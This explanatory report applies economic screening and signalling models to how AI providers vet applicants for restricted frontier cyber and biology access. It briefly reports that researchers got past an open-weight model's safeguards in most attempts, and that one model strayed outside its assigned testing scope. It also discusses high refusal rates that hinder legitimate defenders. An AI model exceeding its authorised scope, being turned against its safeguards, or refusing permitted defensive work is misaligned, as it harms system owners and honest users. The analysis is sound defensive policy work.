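# Screening applicants for restricted access to frontier AI models

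## What the provider decides, and what it cannot see

Screening applicants for restricted access means deciding who may use abilities that an AI developer withholds from the general public. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, can find flaws in software, write code that exploits them, and help with advanced laboratory biology. OpenAI and Anthropic, two American developers, require an application for some of these abilities. The provider, the company that runs the model, has to admit security professionals and scientists while keeping out the few people who would use the same abilities to attack someone. Those few have a strong incentive to pose as professionals. Economists have studied similar problems in insurance, hiring and tax enforcement for half a century, and their models fit the provider's work fairly well.

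### Why the request is not enough

When OpenAI opened its programme in February 2026, it illustrated the difficulty with the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) points out that a developer may type this to patch the flaws or to report them privately to whoever maintains the software. An intruder who has copied somebody else's code can type it too, and the same list of flaws would be useful to both. Such a request is dual-use, meaning that it could serve defence or research as well as an attack.

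A provider that judges only requests can train the model to refuse some of them and can run classifiers, separate automated systems that watch the traffic for suspicious activity. Both methods rely on text, so better classifiers help when attackers write differently from defenders. When the two write the same thing, a filter has to treat them alike, and the provider must choose between blocking the defender and helping the attacker. The surrounding conversation offers some clues, but the attacker writes that too. OpenAI conceded in February that restrictions of this kind had long hindered good-faith work, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported six months later that many defenders still faced high refusal rates across frontier models.

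The provider looks outside the request for information about who is asking, who they work for and whose systems they mean to test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* summarises OpenAI's stated position that risk depends on the user, the trust signals around that user and the level of access, as well as the model.

A provider can partly avoid the problem by giving users the model's results without access to the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access and can try to steer the model towards harm. A user who receives only a patch or a security alert poses much less risk. Anthropic's Claude Security product, for example, runs Mythos 5 over a customer's own code and returns findings with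 suggested fixes, but the customer never prompts the model that did the scan. This suits a hospital that wants its software repaired. It does little for penetration testers, whom a system's owner hires to break in and who need to direct the model freely, so the provider still has to decide which of them to trust.

### From bank customers to model users

Banks have long had to check their customers as well as their transactions. US law requires them to identify customers, find out who really owns a company that opens an account, examine risky clients more closely, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. This is called know-your-customer, or KYC. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed extending KYC to AI compute providers, the firms that rent out the chips on which developers train models. They noted that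 Microsoft had already called for something similar.

Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the government would set a threshold of total computation, at first roughly what developers used to train the leading models of 2023. A customer approaching the threshold would have to prove its identity, name its owners and describe in general terms what the computing power was for. The compute provider would then watch for use that did not fit that description, keep records, and report customers who matched a high-risk profile. Egan and Heim chose a high threshold so that the burden would fall on a few large customers.

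They acknowledged that a stated purpose is hard to verify, partly because cloud companies promise not to look at customers' data. Customers might also split a large project into pieces that each stay under the threshold, much as bank clients broke up their cash transactions once banks had to report those above $10,000. US regulators did not enforce those reporting rules for over a decade, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports and to more evasion by customers. Because people change their behavior in response to checks, a provider cannot treat its applicants as a fixed population to sort.

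Egan and Heim wrote about training new models and set aside the use of finished ones. Screening people who want to use a finished model differs in two ways. The model's provider can read the prompts and answers that pass through its systems, if it keeps them, so it can check a stated purpose against later conduct better than a cloud provider could. But it has no convenient size threshold, since a harmful request can be small, and it has thousands of applicants to screen.

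OpenAI launched the first programme for cybersecurity, Trusted Access for Cyber, as a pilot on 5 February 2026, alongside its GPT-5.3-Codex model. Individuals could verify their identity. According to Willison (2026), by April they did this with a photo of a government ID, which the firm Persona processed. Teams that wanted more permissive models could ask to join an invite-only group. On 14 April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the programme was scaling up to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In May OpenAI launched Daybreak, a wider set of security products, and CyberScoop described Trusted Access as the middle of its three levels. The present two tiers date from 10 August, when OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for advanced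 vulnerability research and security testing.

Anthropic began with a much shorter list. On 7 April, through *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release generally, to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software. Confirming the identity of a company like Apple is easy. Screening became harder nine days later, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with safeguards that block high-risk cyber requests and, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* reported, invited security professionals to join a new Cyber Verification Program. That programme had a single level of access until 6 October 2026. It now has three tiers, Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access, and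 Anthropic is moving the Glasswing members into the last of these. Both companies now have an entry tier open to individuals and let only organisations apply for higher tiers.

OpenAI and Anthropic both run similar programmes for biology. OpenAI opened GPT‑Rosalind, a specialised model, to qualified US enterprises in April and to eligible organisations worldwide in September (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). Anthropic gives researchers access to the advanced biology abilities of *Claude Mythos 5.2* through its Life Sciences Verification Program.

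### The decision in order

The early December 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page describes nearly the whole sequence, and OpenAI's procedure follows roughly the same order.

1. Application. An administrator files one application for an organisation. Independent researchers, maintainers of open-source software and bug bounty hunters (who find flaws for rewards) apply for themselves.
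2. Identity check. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation adds its legal name, address and registration number.
3. Purpose check. The applicant describes the security work, with supporting evidence that grows heavier as the requested access widens.
4. Tier. The provider approves, rejects, or grants less than the applicant asked for. OpenAI weighs identity, risk and intended use here, and also how far the applicant could strengthen the security of others, which is a question about benefit and not about trust. At Anthropic a rejected applicant keeps the public models and may try again after seven days.
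5. Use. The approved user works with fewer refusals and blocks, within limits. Both companies confine ordinary approval to internal work, and at both an organisation's administrator usually has to switch the access on for particular people or projects.
6. Inspection. Anthropic requires participants to let it retain data, apart from organisations with an exemption, so that it can monitor for misuse. By default its staff can review what the automated systems flag.
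7. Withdrawal. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or end access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

The order matters because a mistake does more harm the later it is caught. A provider that catches a false identity at the second step has lost some staff time. If it catches the same person at the sixth, he may already have a working exploit, and withdrawing access blocks his future requests but doesn't take back the answers he has received. Waiting for better evidence also hinders honest teams, who must work with the blocks in place until the provider decides.

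### Who knows what

The applicant knows why he wants access, but the provider does not. Game theorists call this private knowledge his type. The simplest useful model has two types, an honest applicant who will do authorised work and a malicious one who intends to attack. The honest applicant wants the abilities soon, with little paperwork and without exposing confidential code. The malicious applicant wants the same abilities and wants the provider to believe he is honest. He can read the published entry requirements and prepare for them.

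The provider sees an applicant's documents, account and description of their work and, after approval, whatever logs it keeps. It wants to distinguish honest applicants from malicious ones without spending much on screening. It also sells access, so each approval may bring revenue. If it approves an attacker, most of the harm would fall on the attacker's targets, who have no part in the decision. A provider may therefore give that harm too little weight unless law, concern for its reputation or its own policy corrects for this.

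Dividing applicants into two types is a simplification, and actual rules cover more. In an October edition of its programme page, Anthropic listed reasons it might turn an organisation down, including the risk that a government could compel access, the risk that the capabilities could be diverted, and the organisation mainly serving military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. An honest applicant can still fail on those grounds, because the concern is who else might get the capability. OpenAI warns that a model with reduced safeguards carries risks from misalignment as well as misuse. The model itself may act harmfully, and vetting the customer cannot prevent that.

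The provider cannot see hidden types or hidden actions. A hidden type is a fact about the applicant that already exists when he applies. A hidden action is something he does after approval, which the provider will not learn of unless it looks. A car insurer faces both problems, because it does not know which new customers are reckless or which careful ones will start taking risks once they are insured. (Textbooks call these problems adverse selection and moral hazard.) In a cyber programme, a criminal who applies in the name of a security firm is an example of a hidden type. An example of a hidden action is a real penetration tester, properly approved, who uses the model against a system without its owner's permission.

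Requiring stronger evidence from applicants can keep out the criminal but not the tester, whose documents are genuine. Inspecting how they use the model can catch either of them, since the criminal gains nothing from his access until he misuses it, but only after the misuse has begun.

### Three models

The economic models that fit these problems differ mainly in who moves first and in what is hidden.

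In signalling, the applicant moves first. He knows whether his type is honest or malicious and chooses what to show, and the provider decides after seeing it. A signal is anything an applicant shows or does that may reveal his type, such as a public record of flaws he has reported over several years. If honest applicants produce such a record and malicious ones do not find it worth the trouble, the outcome is separating, and the provider can tell the types apart. If both produce the record, or neither does, the outcome is pooling, and the provider knows no more than it did before anyone applied. Many real cases fall in between, where some attackers imitate the signal, so it is evidence that an applicant is honest but not proof.

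In the narrow sense of screening that economists use, the provider first publishes a menu of offers, each with its own abilities and conditions, and the applicant then picks one. An insurer does this when it offers a cheap policy with a large excess and an expensive one with a small excess. It expects careful drivers to choose the cheap policy, so it can infer who is careful without asking them. Anthropic's procedure has moved somewhat in this direction. In October it asked for a single application and placed each applicant in the highest tier that the information supported. By December, applicants chose a tier and supplied the evidence for it. Whether malicious applicants then choose differently from honest ones depends on what each tier offers and requires.

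An inspection game models hidden action and can leave out the user's type. The user already has access and chooses whether to misuse it, while the provider chooses whether to check. Neither knows what the other has done. Users would gain from misuse if the provider never checked, but checking would be wasted effort if nobody misused the access. The provider therefore has to decide how often to check, as a tax authority does with audits.

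In a working programme, the provider plays all three games with the same people, and the later games affect the earlier ones. A malicious applicant who expects inspection has less to gain from a convincing application, because he may lose access soon after he first misuses it. Inspection deters him less if he can return the following week under another name, so its value depends partly on how well the provider checked his identity at the start.

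## Estimating the stakes when almost every applicant is honest

A provider never knows for certain whether an applicant is honest or malicious, so it has to decide how much doubt to accept. That depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Rejecting an honest applicant loses B, the value of giving that applicant the restricted abilities. Approving a malicious applicant causes H, the marginal harm, which is the harm he does with those abilities beyond what he could do with the next best model available to him.

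B and H both measure the difference between having the restricted model and not having it, and both are easy to overstate. Since a rejected applicant can still use the public model, B may be only the value of somewhat faster work. If an attacker could do $2 million of damage with a model he downloads for free and $3 million with the restricted one, H is $1 million. Inspection after approval lowers H further if it cuts his access short.

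### The rejection threshold

Let p be the probability, given everything the provider has seen, that an applicant is malicious. Approving him gains B with probability 1 − p and costs H with probability p, so approval is worth (1 − p)B − pH on average. Rejecting him is worth zero, because B and H both measure the change from rejection. The provider should therefore reject him when pH is greater than (1 − p)B, which rearranges to:

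p > B / (B + H)

If H is $1 million and B is $1,000, the threshold is about 0.1%, and the provider should turn away an applicant who is 99.8% likely to be honest. If B is $10,000, the threshold is about 1%, and the provider should admit the same applicant.

H is an average, so it is also $1 million if nine approved attackers achieve nothing and a tenth does $10 million of damage. A provider that fears a rare disaster more than its average cost suggests should use a larger figure. A provider that counts only its own gains and losses will understate H, but it will also understate B, because it leaves out the benefit to everyone who runs the software that an honest applicant repairs.

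### One hundred thousand applicants

Suppose that 100,000 people apply, ten of them are malicious, and H is $1 million. These are round numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured the real values.

With no check, each applicant has a 0.01% chance of being malicious, which is below both thresholds, so the provider should approve everyone. At B = $1,000, it would gain about $100 million from the honest applicants and lose $10 million to the attackers. Screening is worth its cost only if it improves on that result.

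The answer changes when H is much larger, as it might be for help with a biological weapon. With B at $10,000 and H at $1 billion, the threshold falls to one in 100,000. The risk from an applicant the provider knows nothing about is ten times that threshold, so the provider should admit only people with evidence in their favour.

In such a group, a check that flags 95% of malicious applicants and 2% of honest ones would flag, on average, 9.5 attackers and about 2,000 honest people. Only 0.47% of those flagged would be malicious, or about one attacker for every 210 honest applicants.

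That 0.47% lies between the two thresholds. At B = $1,000, rejecting everyone flagged prevents $9.5 million of harm and forgoes $2 million of honest work, a gain of about $7.5 million before the cost of checking. At B = $10,000, the same rejections forgo $20 million of honest work, and the provider loses about $10.5 million compared with approving everyone. The break-even value of B is about $4,750. The check is equally accurate in both cases, so the provider needs to know more than its accuracy to decide what to do with a flag.

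### Why most alarms are false

Engineers who monitor computer networks for break-ins face the same problem. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small site that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so only 20 records in the million belong to an attack. Even if a detector recognises all 20 and raises a false alarm on only one innocent record in 100,000, a third of its alarms are false. If the false alarm rate is one in 1,000, about 98% of its alarms are false.

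The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare the event is. Axelsson's medical illustration uses the same base rate as the example here. One person in 10,000 has a disease, and a test is right 99% of the time for both the sick and the healthy. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who get a wrong result far outnumber the sick.

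Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit a detector much more than missed attacks do. At his lower false-alarm rate, 58% of alarms are correct for a detector that misses 30% of intrusions, compared with 66% for one that misses none. False alarms also matter more for the provider. At B = $10,000, cutting the share of honest applicants it flags from 2% to 1% would save $10 million if it rejects everyone it flags, while catching the last 5% of attackers would save $500,000.

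Axelsson considered a detector useless once most of its alarms were false, because the person on duty would stop paying attention. The threshold rule has no such cut-off. At B = $1,000, a flag that is wrong 99.5% of the time is still a good enough reason to reject an applicant. But his concern does apply to the staff who review the flags. He cited research on operators in power stations and paper mills suggesting that most would have lost all faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings were false, though he said nobody had run such experiments in computer security. A reviewer who opens 210 honest files for each malicious one has far more reason to stop looking closely.

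### A second look at the flagged

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma. A firm that acts on every alarm incurs high costs from the false ones, but if it ignores alarms, its detector is useless. A provider can avoid this dilemma by examining flagged applicants more closely before deciding.

Suppose staff review each flagged applicant at a cost of $200. They reject 90% of the malicious ones and 5% of the honest ones, and their errors are independent of the first check's. They would then reject 8.55 malicious applicants and about 100 honest ones. At B = $10,000, this prevents $8.55 million of harm, forgoes $1 million of honest work and costs $400,000 in staff time. The net gain is about $7.15 million, compared with a loss of $10.5 million from rejecting everyone flagged.

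The table compares each policy with approving everyone and leaves out the cost of the first check.

| Policy | Malicious rejected | Honest rejected | Gain at B = $1,000 | Gain at B = $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everyone flagged | 9.5 | 2,000 | $7.5 million | −$10.5 million |
| Review the flagged | 8.55 | 100 | $8.05 million | $7.15 million |
| Review all applicants, with no first check | 9 | 5,000 | −$16 million | −$61 million |

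The last row shows why two stages suit a mostly honest population. Reviewing all 100,000 people costs $20 million, twice the harm that all ten attackers could do, so it would lose money even if the reviewers never made a mistake. A cheap first check clears most people at once and leaves only the rest for careful review. This also reduces wrong rejections. Reviewers who wrongly reject 5% of the honest people they review would turn away about 5,000 if they reviewed everyone, but only 100 if they reviewed just the 2,000 honest people flagged by the first check. However, more attackers get through with two stages, 1.45 on average instead of 0.5, and the provider still turns away about twelve honest applicants for each malicious one.

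Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, puts the one-time cost of established identity-verification services at under $2 per user. Using such a service as the first stage would cost less than $200,000 for 100,000 applicants, which is less than 3% of a $7.15 million gain. But an identity check only shows who someone is, and a criminal with no record can pass it under his own name. A first stage that caught 95% of attackers would need other evidence and would cost more.

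The procedure can tolerate a lot of the reviewer fatigue that worried Axelsson. Excluding the cost of the first check, it breaks even at B = $10,000 if reviewers catch about 15% of the attackers they see.

The result is more sensitive to correlated errors. The calculation assumed that an honest person whom the first check flags is no more likely than any other honest person to look suspicious to a reviewer. That assumption fails if both stages rely on the same facts. The automatic check may flag an independent researcher with no employer, a new account and a foreign address, and a reviewer who sees only those details may well reject the researcher too. If reviewers wrongly reject 41% of the honest people they see instead of 5%, the gain at B = $10,000 disappears. In the worst case, they confirm every flag and the provider loses $10.9 million, which is the $10.5 million it would have lost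 without reviewers plus their pay.

Correlated results do less damage among malicious applicants. If the first check flags the clumsier attackers, reviewers will catch more than 90% of those flagged, which helps a little. Skilled attackers whom the first check misses never reach a reviewer. The risk is different if all ten attackers work for one group and use the same forged papers. The provider still catches 9.5 on average at the first stage, but it has a 95% chance of catching all ten and a 5% chance of catching none.

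A second stage is therefore justified mainly by the information it adds. A reviewer who phones the applicant's employer learns something that neither the first check nor a slower rereading of the form could reveal.

### Where a base rate could come from

OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published the share of their applicants who turned out to be malicious. Axelsson, who lacked similar data, said that figures for real intrusion attempts were hard to get and assumed one or two a day.

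A provider can't work out the rate of malicious applicants from the number of people it flags. In the example, the check flags about 2,009 people if ten are malicious and 2,000 if none are. If the provider assumes that the check flags 2% of honest people when it actually flags 2.1%, its expected total will be off by 100, which hides the difference of nine.

A random audit does little better at this scale. Suppose the provider investigates 1,000 applicants and judges every one correctly. At the assumed rate of attackers, it has a 90% chance of finding none. If it finds none, it can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.3%, which is 30 times the assumed figure.

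The number of approved users confirmed to have misused the model is a lower bound on the number who did. To estimate the total, the provider must divide the confirmed count by the share of attackers it catches, which is hard to measure.

A provider might estimate the share of applicants who are malicious from its ordinary users, of whom it has far more. But applicants differ from other users because honest and malicious people each choose whether to apply. A service might have ten million users, 20 of them malicious. If 1% of the honest users have a reason to want the restricted abilities and apply, there are about 100,000 honest applicants. If half of the malicious users apply, there are ten malicious ones. The base rate among applicants is then 50 times the rate among users, because a malicious user is 50 times as likely to apply as an honest one.

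The 1% is invented, but a small figure is plausible. Wybitul estimated from Anthropic's usage data that requiring verification for every question related to pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. That is a share of queries, so it can't be used as the share of users who would apply, but it does suggest that most users of a general-purpose model would have little reason to apply.

The provider can also calculate how common malicious applicants must be to change its decision. At B = $10,000, rejecting everyone flagged becomes worthwhile when about 21 applicants in 100,000 are malicious. Adding the human review is worthwhile with as few as two in 100,000, excluding the cost of the first check. So a provider that doesn't know whether five or 50 applicants in 100,000 are malicious can't tell whether to reject on a flag alone, but it can be fairly confident that flagged applicants deserve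 a second look. This may be the best practical argument for two stages, given how little anyone knows about the rate.

The base rate also changes, because attackers respond to what the provider offers. An attacker has reason to apply when his chance of approval, multiplied by what access is worth to him, exceeds the cost of applying. If a convincing false application costs $20,000 and succeeds one time in ten, only attackers who expect to make more than $200,000 from access will file one. If a new model doubles what each attacker can make, those who would have made more than $100,000 with the old model now have reason to apply. Honest demand may grow too, but the number of working security professionals limits it, and many of them already had reason to apply. The base rate therefore tends to rise with the value of access. H also rises, since a more capable model usually lets an attacker do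 more damage.

The same reasoning undermines the advice to approve everyone when there is no check, because that advice is based on a fixed number of attackers, ten. If the provider dropped screening, a false application would take almost no effort and always succeed, so many more attackers would apply. At B = $1,000, open approval stops being worthwhile once about 100 of the 100,000 applicants are attackers. Screening also deters some attackers from applying, and the gains in the table leave out that benefit.

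### What attackers can get elsewhere

H depends on the next best model, which for many attackers is now an open-weight one. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the trained model's numerical parameters, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. The developer can't monitor or withdraw these copies, and users can often train away the refusals. When OpenAI launched its programme in February, it predicted that cyber-capable models from many providers, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available.

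In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published its first public estimate of how far the leading open-weight models are behind the closed frontier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks that each tested a particular skill, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations.

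Newer estimates concern GLM-5.3, which the same company released in August. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology put it about four months behind leading US systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index from the research group Epoch AI and estimated a lag of six to seven months. These two estimates rest on different tests, and the results of AISI's own two kinds of test differed by almost as much. By December the lag in general ability may have been even shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the closest open-weight model 93 days behind, but did not measure cyber skills.

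A lag in months is only a rough guide to H, because models a few months apart can differ greatly in what they can do. Another Chinese model, Kimi K3, scored 32% when AISI and its US counterpart tested it on building exploits for flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine. The leading US models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

H also depends on the job. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports a November comparison in which a security firm planted flaws in web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, found 93% of them per run, more than any of the five closed models tested. The firm chose the set-up, and the closed models were commercial ones from Google, xAI and OpenAI. Still, an attacker looking for ordinary website flaws seems to gain little from a restricted tier.

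The ability to build exploits, which first led Anthropic to restrict Claude Mythos Preview in April, has also spread. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write for Anthropic that comparable models have now arrived. According to company figures reported by AsiaOne, GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%. Fasano and colleagues also used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic sells a closed model and gains from a warning about open ones. But the finding also implies that its restriction on exploit building now protects much less than it did in April, which is awkward for the company to publish.

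The gap was still wide on longer attacks. AsiaOne reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a different set. In December, AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, where the older GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and that the network had no human defenders. Even so, the results suggest that H rises with a new frontier model and falls as open-weight models catch up.

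In the example with B = $10,000, when H falls from $1 million to $200,000, the gain from two-stage screening drops from $7.15 million to about $300,000. If H is below roughly $164,000, the review has no net gain.

That calculation overstates the case for relaxing the rules because it holds B fixed. An honest applicant can download GLM-5.3 too, so if it is a good substitute, approval is worth less to him. If B and H fell by the same proportion, the threshold would hardly move, although each review would still cost $200 and would prevent less harm. H probably falls further than B, because the open models suit attackers better than defenders. AsiaOne reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks in Irregular's tests. In the web-application comparison, DeepSeek's model strayed outside its assigned lead more often than the others did. Infosecurity Magazine points out that this hardly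 matters to an attacker but could lead a defender to touch systems he has no permission to test.

A provider needs a separate estimate of H for biology, because none of this applies there. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. Within cybersecurity, the lag suggests that a provider should review its entry requirements for a given ability every few months, because the case for withholding that ability weakens once attackers can download something similar. If an approval automatically extends to each new model, access can instead become too loose, because the provider may have admitted the applicant when H was low and the next release can suddenly raise it.

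## Choosing evidence that costs more to fake than to show

Besides reviewing applications, a provider can discourage some attackers from applying by asking for evidence that honest applicants can supply easily and malicious ones cannot. The standard account of when this works comes from a paper about education and wages.

### Spence's job market

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes an employer who cannot tell how productive applicants are until they have worked for him for a while, so he has to hire based on what he can observe. Spence called observable traits that applicants cannot change, such as age, "indices", and those they can change at a cost, such as education, "signals". Education distinguishes productive applicants from unproductive ones only if it costs productive people less, counting time and effort as well as money. If it cost everyone the same, everyone would acquire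 the same amount.

In Spence's example, less productive workers produce 1 for the employer and more productive workers produce 2. An amount of education y costs a less productive worker y and a more productive worker y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a threshold y\* and 1 to everyone else. Reaching the threshold raises a worker's wage by 1, which exceeds the cost for less productive workers only if y\* is below 1, and for more productive workers only if y\* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups perfectly, even though education in this example doesn't make anyone more productive.

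An education threshold of 1.9 sorts workers no better than a threshold of 1.1 and costs the productive ones more. Everybody may even be worse off than if employers had never looked at education. If the two groups are equally large and employers can't tell them apart, they pay everyone the average, 1.5. When employers use education to tell them apart, the less productive workers get 1, and the others get 2 but have less than 1.5 left after paying for their education.

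The same market can settle into pooling, where everyone studies to the same threshold. Suppose the employer assumes that anyone below the threshold is unproductive and expects average output from those who reach it. If the two groups are equal in size and the threshold is 0.4, even less productive workers will study, because it raises their wage from 1 to 1.5. The employer learns nothing, but any worker who stopped studying would be worse off. Spence concluded that a job requirement can persist without conveying any information. A provider's long application form would be such a requirement if every applicant, honest or malicious, filled it in because leaving it blank meant rejection.

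Pooling can also occur when nobody studies. If the employer pays 1.5 to people without education and 2 to people above a threshold greater than 1, neither group will study for the extra 0.5. The employer then never meets anyone who reached the threshold, so he can't find out whether his opinion of such people is wrong. Similarly, a provider that turns away everyone without a registered company never learns how the independent researchers would have behaved.

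### A testing firm and two impostors

Spence's workers all gain the same amount from the higher wage. Applicants for restricted access do not, and some malicious ones may value it far more than honest ones do. Evidence therefore separates the types when it meets two conditions:

- Showing it costs an honest applicant less than access is worth to him.
- Faking it costs a malicious applicant more than access is worth to him.

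Suppose a real penetration-testing firm values access at $10,000. It already has clients, staff and tax records, so documenting them costs only $500. An impostor has to fabricate all of this, which costs $30,000. An opportunist who also values access at $10,000 won't apply. A criminal gang that values access at $500,000 will, even with only a 7% chance of approval.

This outcome is partly separating. *Deception by Design* (2015), which applies signalling games to network defence, associates separating outcomes with truthful behaviour, pooling outcomes with deceptive behaviour, and partly separating outcomes with partly truthful behaviour. The evidence still helps the provider screen applicants. Suppose that the ten malicious applicants among the 100,000 in the earlier example are eight opportunists and two gangs. If every honest applicant shows the evidence and only the gangs fake it, it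 is five times as common among honest applicants as among malicious ones, a likelihood ratio of five. Among applicants who show the evidence, the malicious share is about two in 100,000, down from ten in 100,000 among all applicants.

However, the likelihood ratio is based on the number of applicants, and those who remain have the most to gain. If each opportunist would do $100,000 of harm and each gang $4.6 million, the total is the same $10 million as before, but keeping out all eight opportunists prevents only $800,000 of it.

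The cost to honest applicants also matters. If all 100,000 applicants had to spend $500 on paperwork, the honest ones would spend about $50 million in total, and the requirement would have to keep out 500 opportunists to justify that cost. If only applicants flagged by a first check had to supply the paperwork, the 2,000 or so honest people among them would spend $1 million, and the requirement would have to keep out only ten opportunists.

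The provider could try to deter the gang by asking for more demanding evidence. If both costs rose in proportion, evidence 17 times as demanding would cost the firm $8,500 and the gang $510,000, and only the firm would apply. This works because faking the evidence costs 60 times as much as showing it, while access is worth only 50 times as much to the gang as to the firm. If the ratio of costs were not higher than the ratio of values, no level of demand would separate the two. Even here, the firm gains only $1,500 from access it values at $10,000, and any honest applicant who values access at less than $8,500 would not apply. The provider may also find no document demanding enough to deter the gang but not the firm. Spence illustrated this problem with education that comes only in amounts of one or three, where one is too little to distinguish the groups and three is too much for anyone to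 want.

The cost of faking evidence is the cost of the cheapest way to do it. If an impostor can borrow a real firm's identity for $2,000, perhaps by bribing an employee, opportunists will apply too, and screeners can't use the evidence to tell them from legitimate applicants. Requiring more documents may not help, because the borrowed identity comes with the firm's whole record.

A fee costs every applicant the same. At $5,000, the firm, the opportunist and the gang all pay, because access is worth more than that to each of them. Above $10,000, only the gang still pays. A fee alone excludes malicious applicants only if they value access less than honest applicants do, and the most dangerous ones probably value it more.

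| Requirement | Cost to the firm | Cost to an impostor | Who applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, if the impostor must fabricate a firm | $500 | $30,000 | Firm, gang |
| The same documents, if he can borrow an identity | $500 | $2,000 | Firm, opportunist, gang |
| Documents 17 times as demanding, all fabricated | $8,500 | $510,000 | Firm |
| Fee of $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | Firm, opportunist, gang |
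| Fee of $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 | Gang |

A fee deters more malicious applicants when it is combined with a review they usually fail. The reviewers in the earlier example reject 90% of malicious applicants and 5% of honest ones. If they reviewed everyone, the opportunist would have to pay $5,000 for a 10% chance of getting access worth $10,000 to him. That chance is worth only $1,000, so he would stay out. The firm would still pay because its 95% chance is worth $9,500, and so would the gang, because its 10% chance is worth $50,000.

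### Why a stated purpose proves nothing

Writing "defensive security research" on a form takes no effort for an honest applicant or an attacker. Economists call such a statement cheap talk. It can still be informative if the speaker's wishes depend on the truth. A patient has good reason to tell a doctor which knee hurts, because he wants that knee treated. *Issues in Communication Game* states that a message is informative only if the sender's preference about what the receiver does depends on the sender's type. Honest and malicious applicants both want approval, so both claim to be defenders, and the claim doesn't help a reviewer tell them apart.

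An applicant's unverified claims carry some information when its interests partly agree with the provider's. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that the informed side then reports only a range in which the truth lies. Suppose a legitimate firm needs between 0 and 100 hours of access a month, with every figure equally likely. The provider wants to grant what the firm needs, but the firm wants ten hours more. The provider can't believe an exact figure, because every firm would add ten to it. It can believe "under 30" or "over 30" if it grants 15 hours for the first answer and 65 for the second, the average need in each range. A firm that needs exactly 30 hours would like 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. Firms that need less prefer 15 and firms that need more prefer 65, so none gains by lying. If firms wanted 25 or more extra hours, even this rough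 answer would stop being credible.

An applicant who wants approval whether or not he is honest will state an acceptable purpose either way, so the provider learns nothing about his honesty from that statement alone. It may still learn about matters on which their interests conflict less. For example, a firm that tests websites has little reason to say that it tests car software, because it wants access suited to its own work. A stated purpose is also more useful when the provider can check it or compare it with the user's later behavior, because a false statement then carries a risk.

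### How evidence loses value when more depends on it

Most applications are harder to fake than a bare claim, but they can still be faked. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models communication of this kind. Lying may have a downside for the liar because an audit could expose him, because forging evidence takes time and money, or because he dislikes lying. In the model, the sender wants the receiver to place him higher on a scale than he belongs, and the downside grows with the size of the lie. Almost everyone exaggerates. The receiver expects this and discounts what he hears, so someone who told the plain truth would look worse than he is. Similarly, an honest researcher who describes her experience modestly will look less qualified than she is if the provider has learned to discount every application.

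Raising the cost of lying reduces exaggeration but never separates everyone. The people at the top of Kartik's scale always make the same claim, because the best of them have no higher claim to make. On an application form, the highest category of experience would contain both people who belong there and people who exaggerated to get in.

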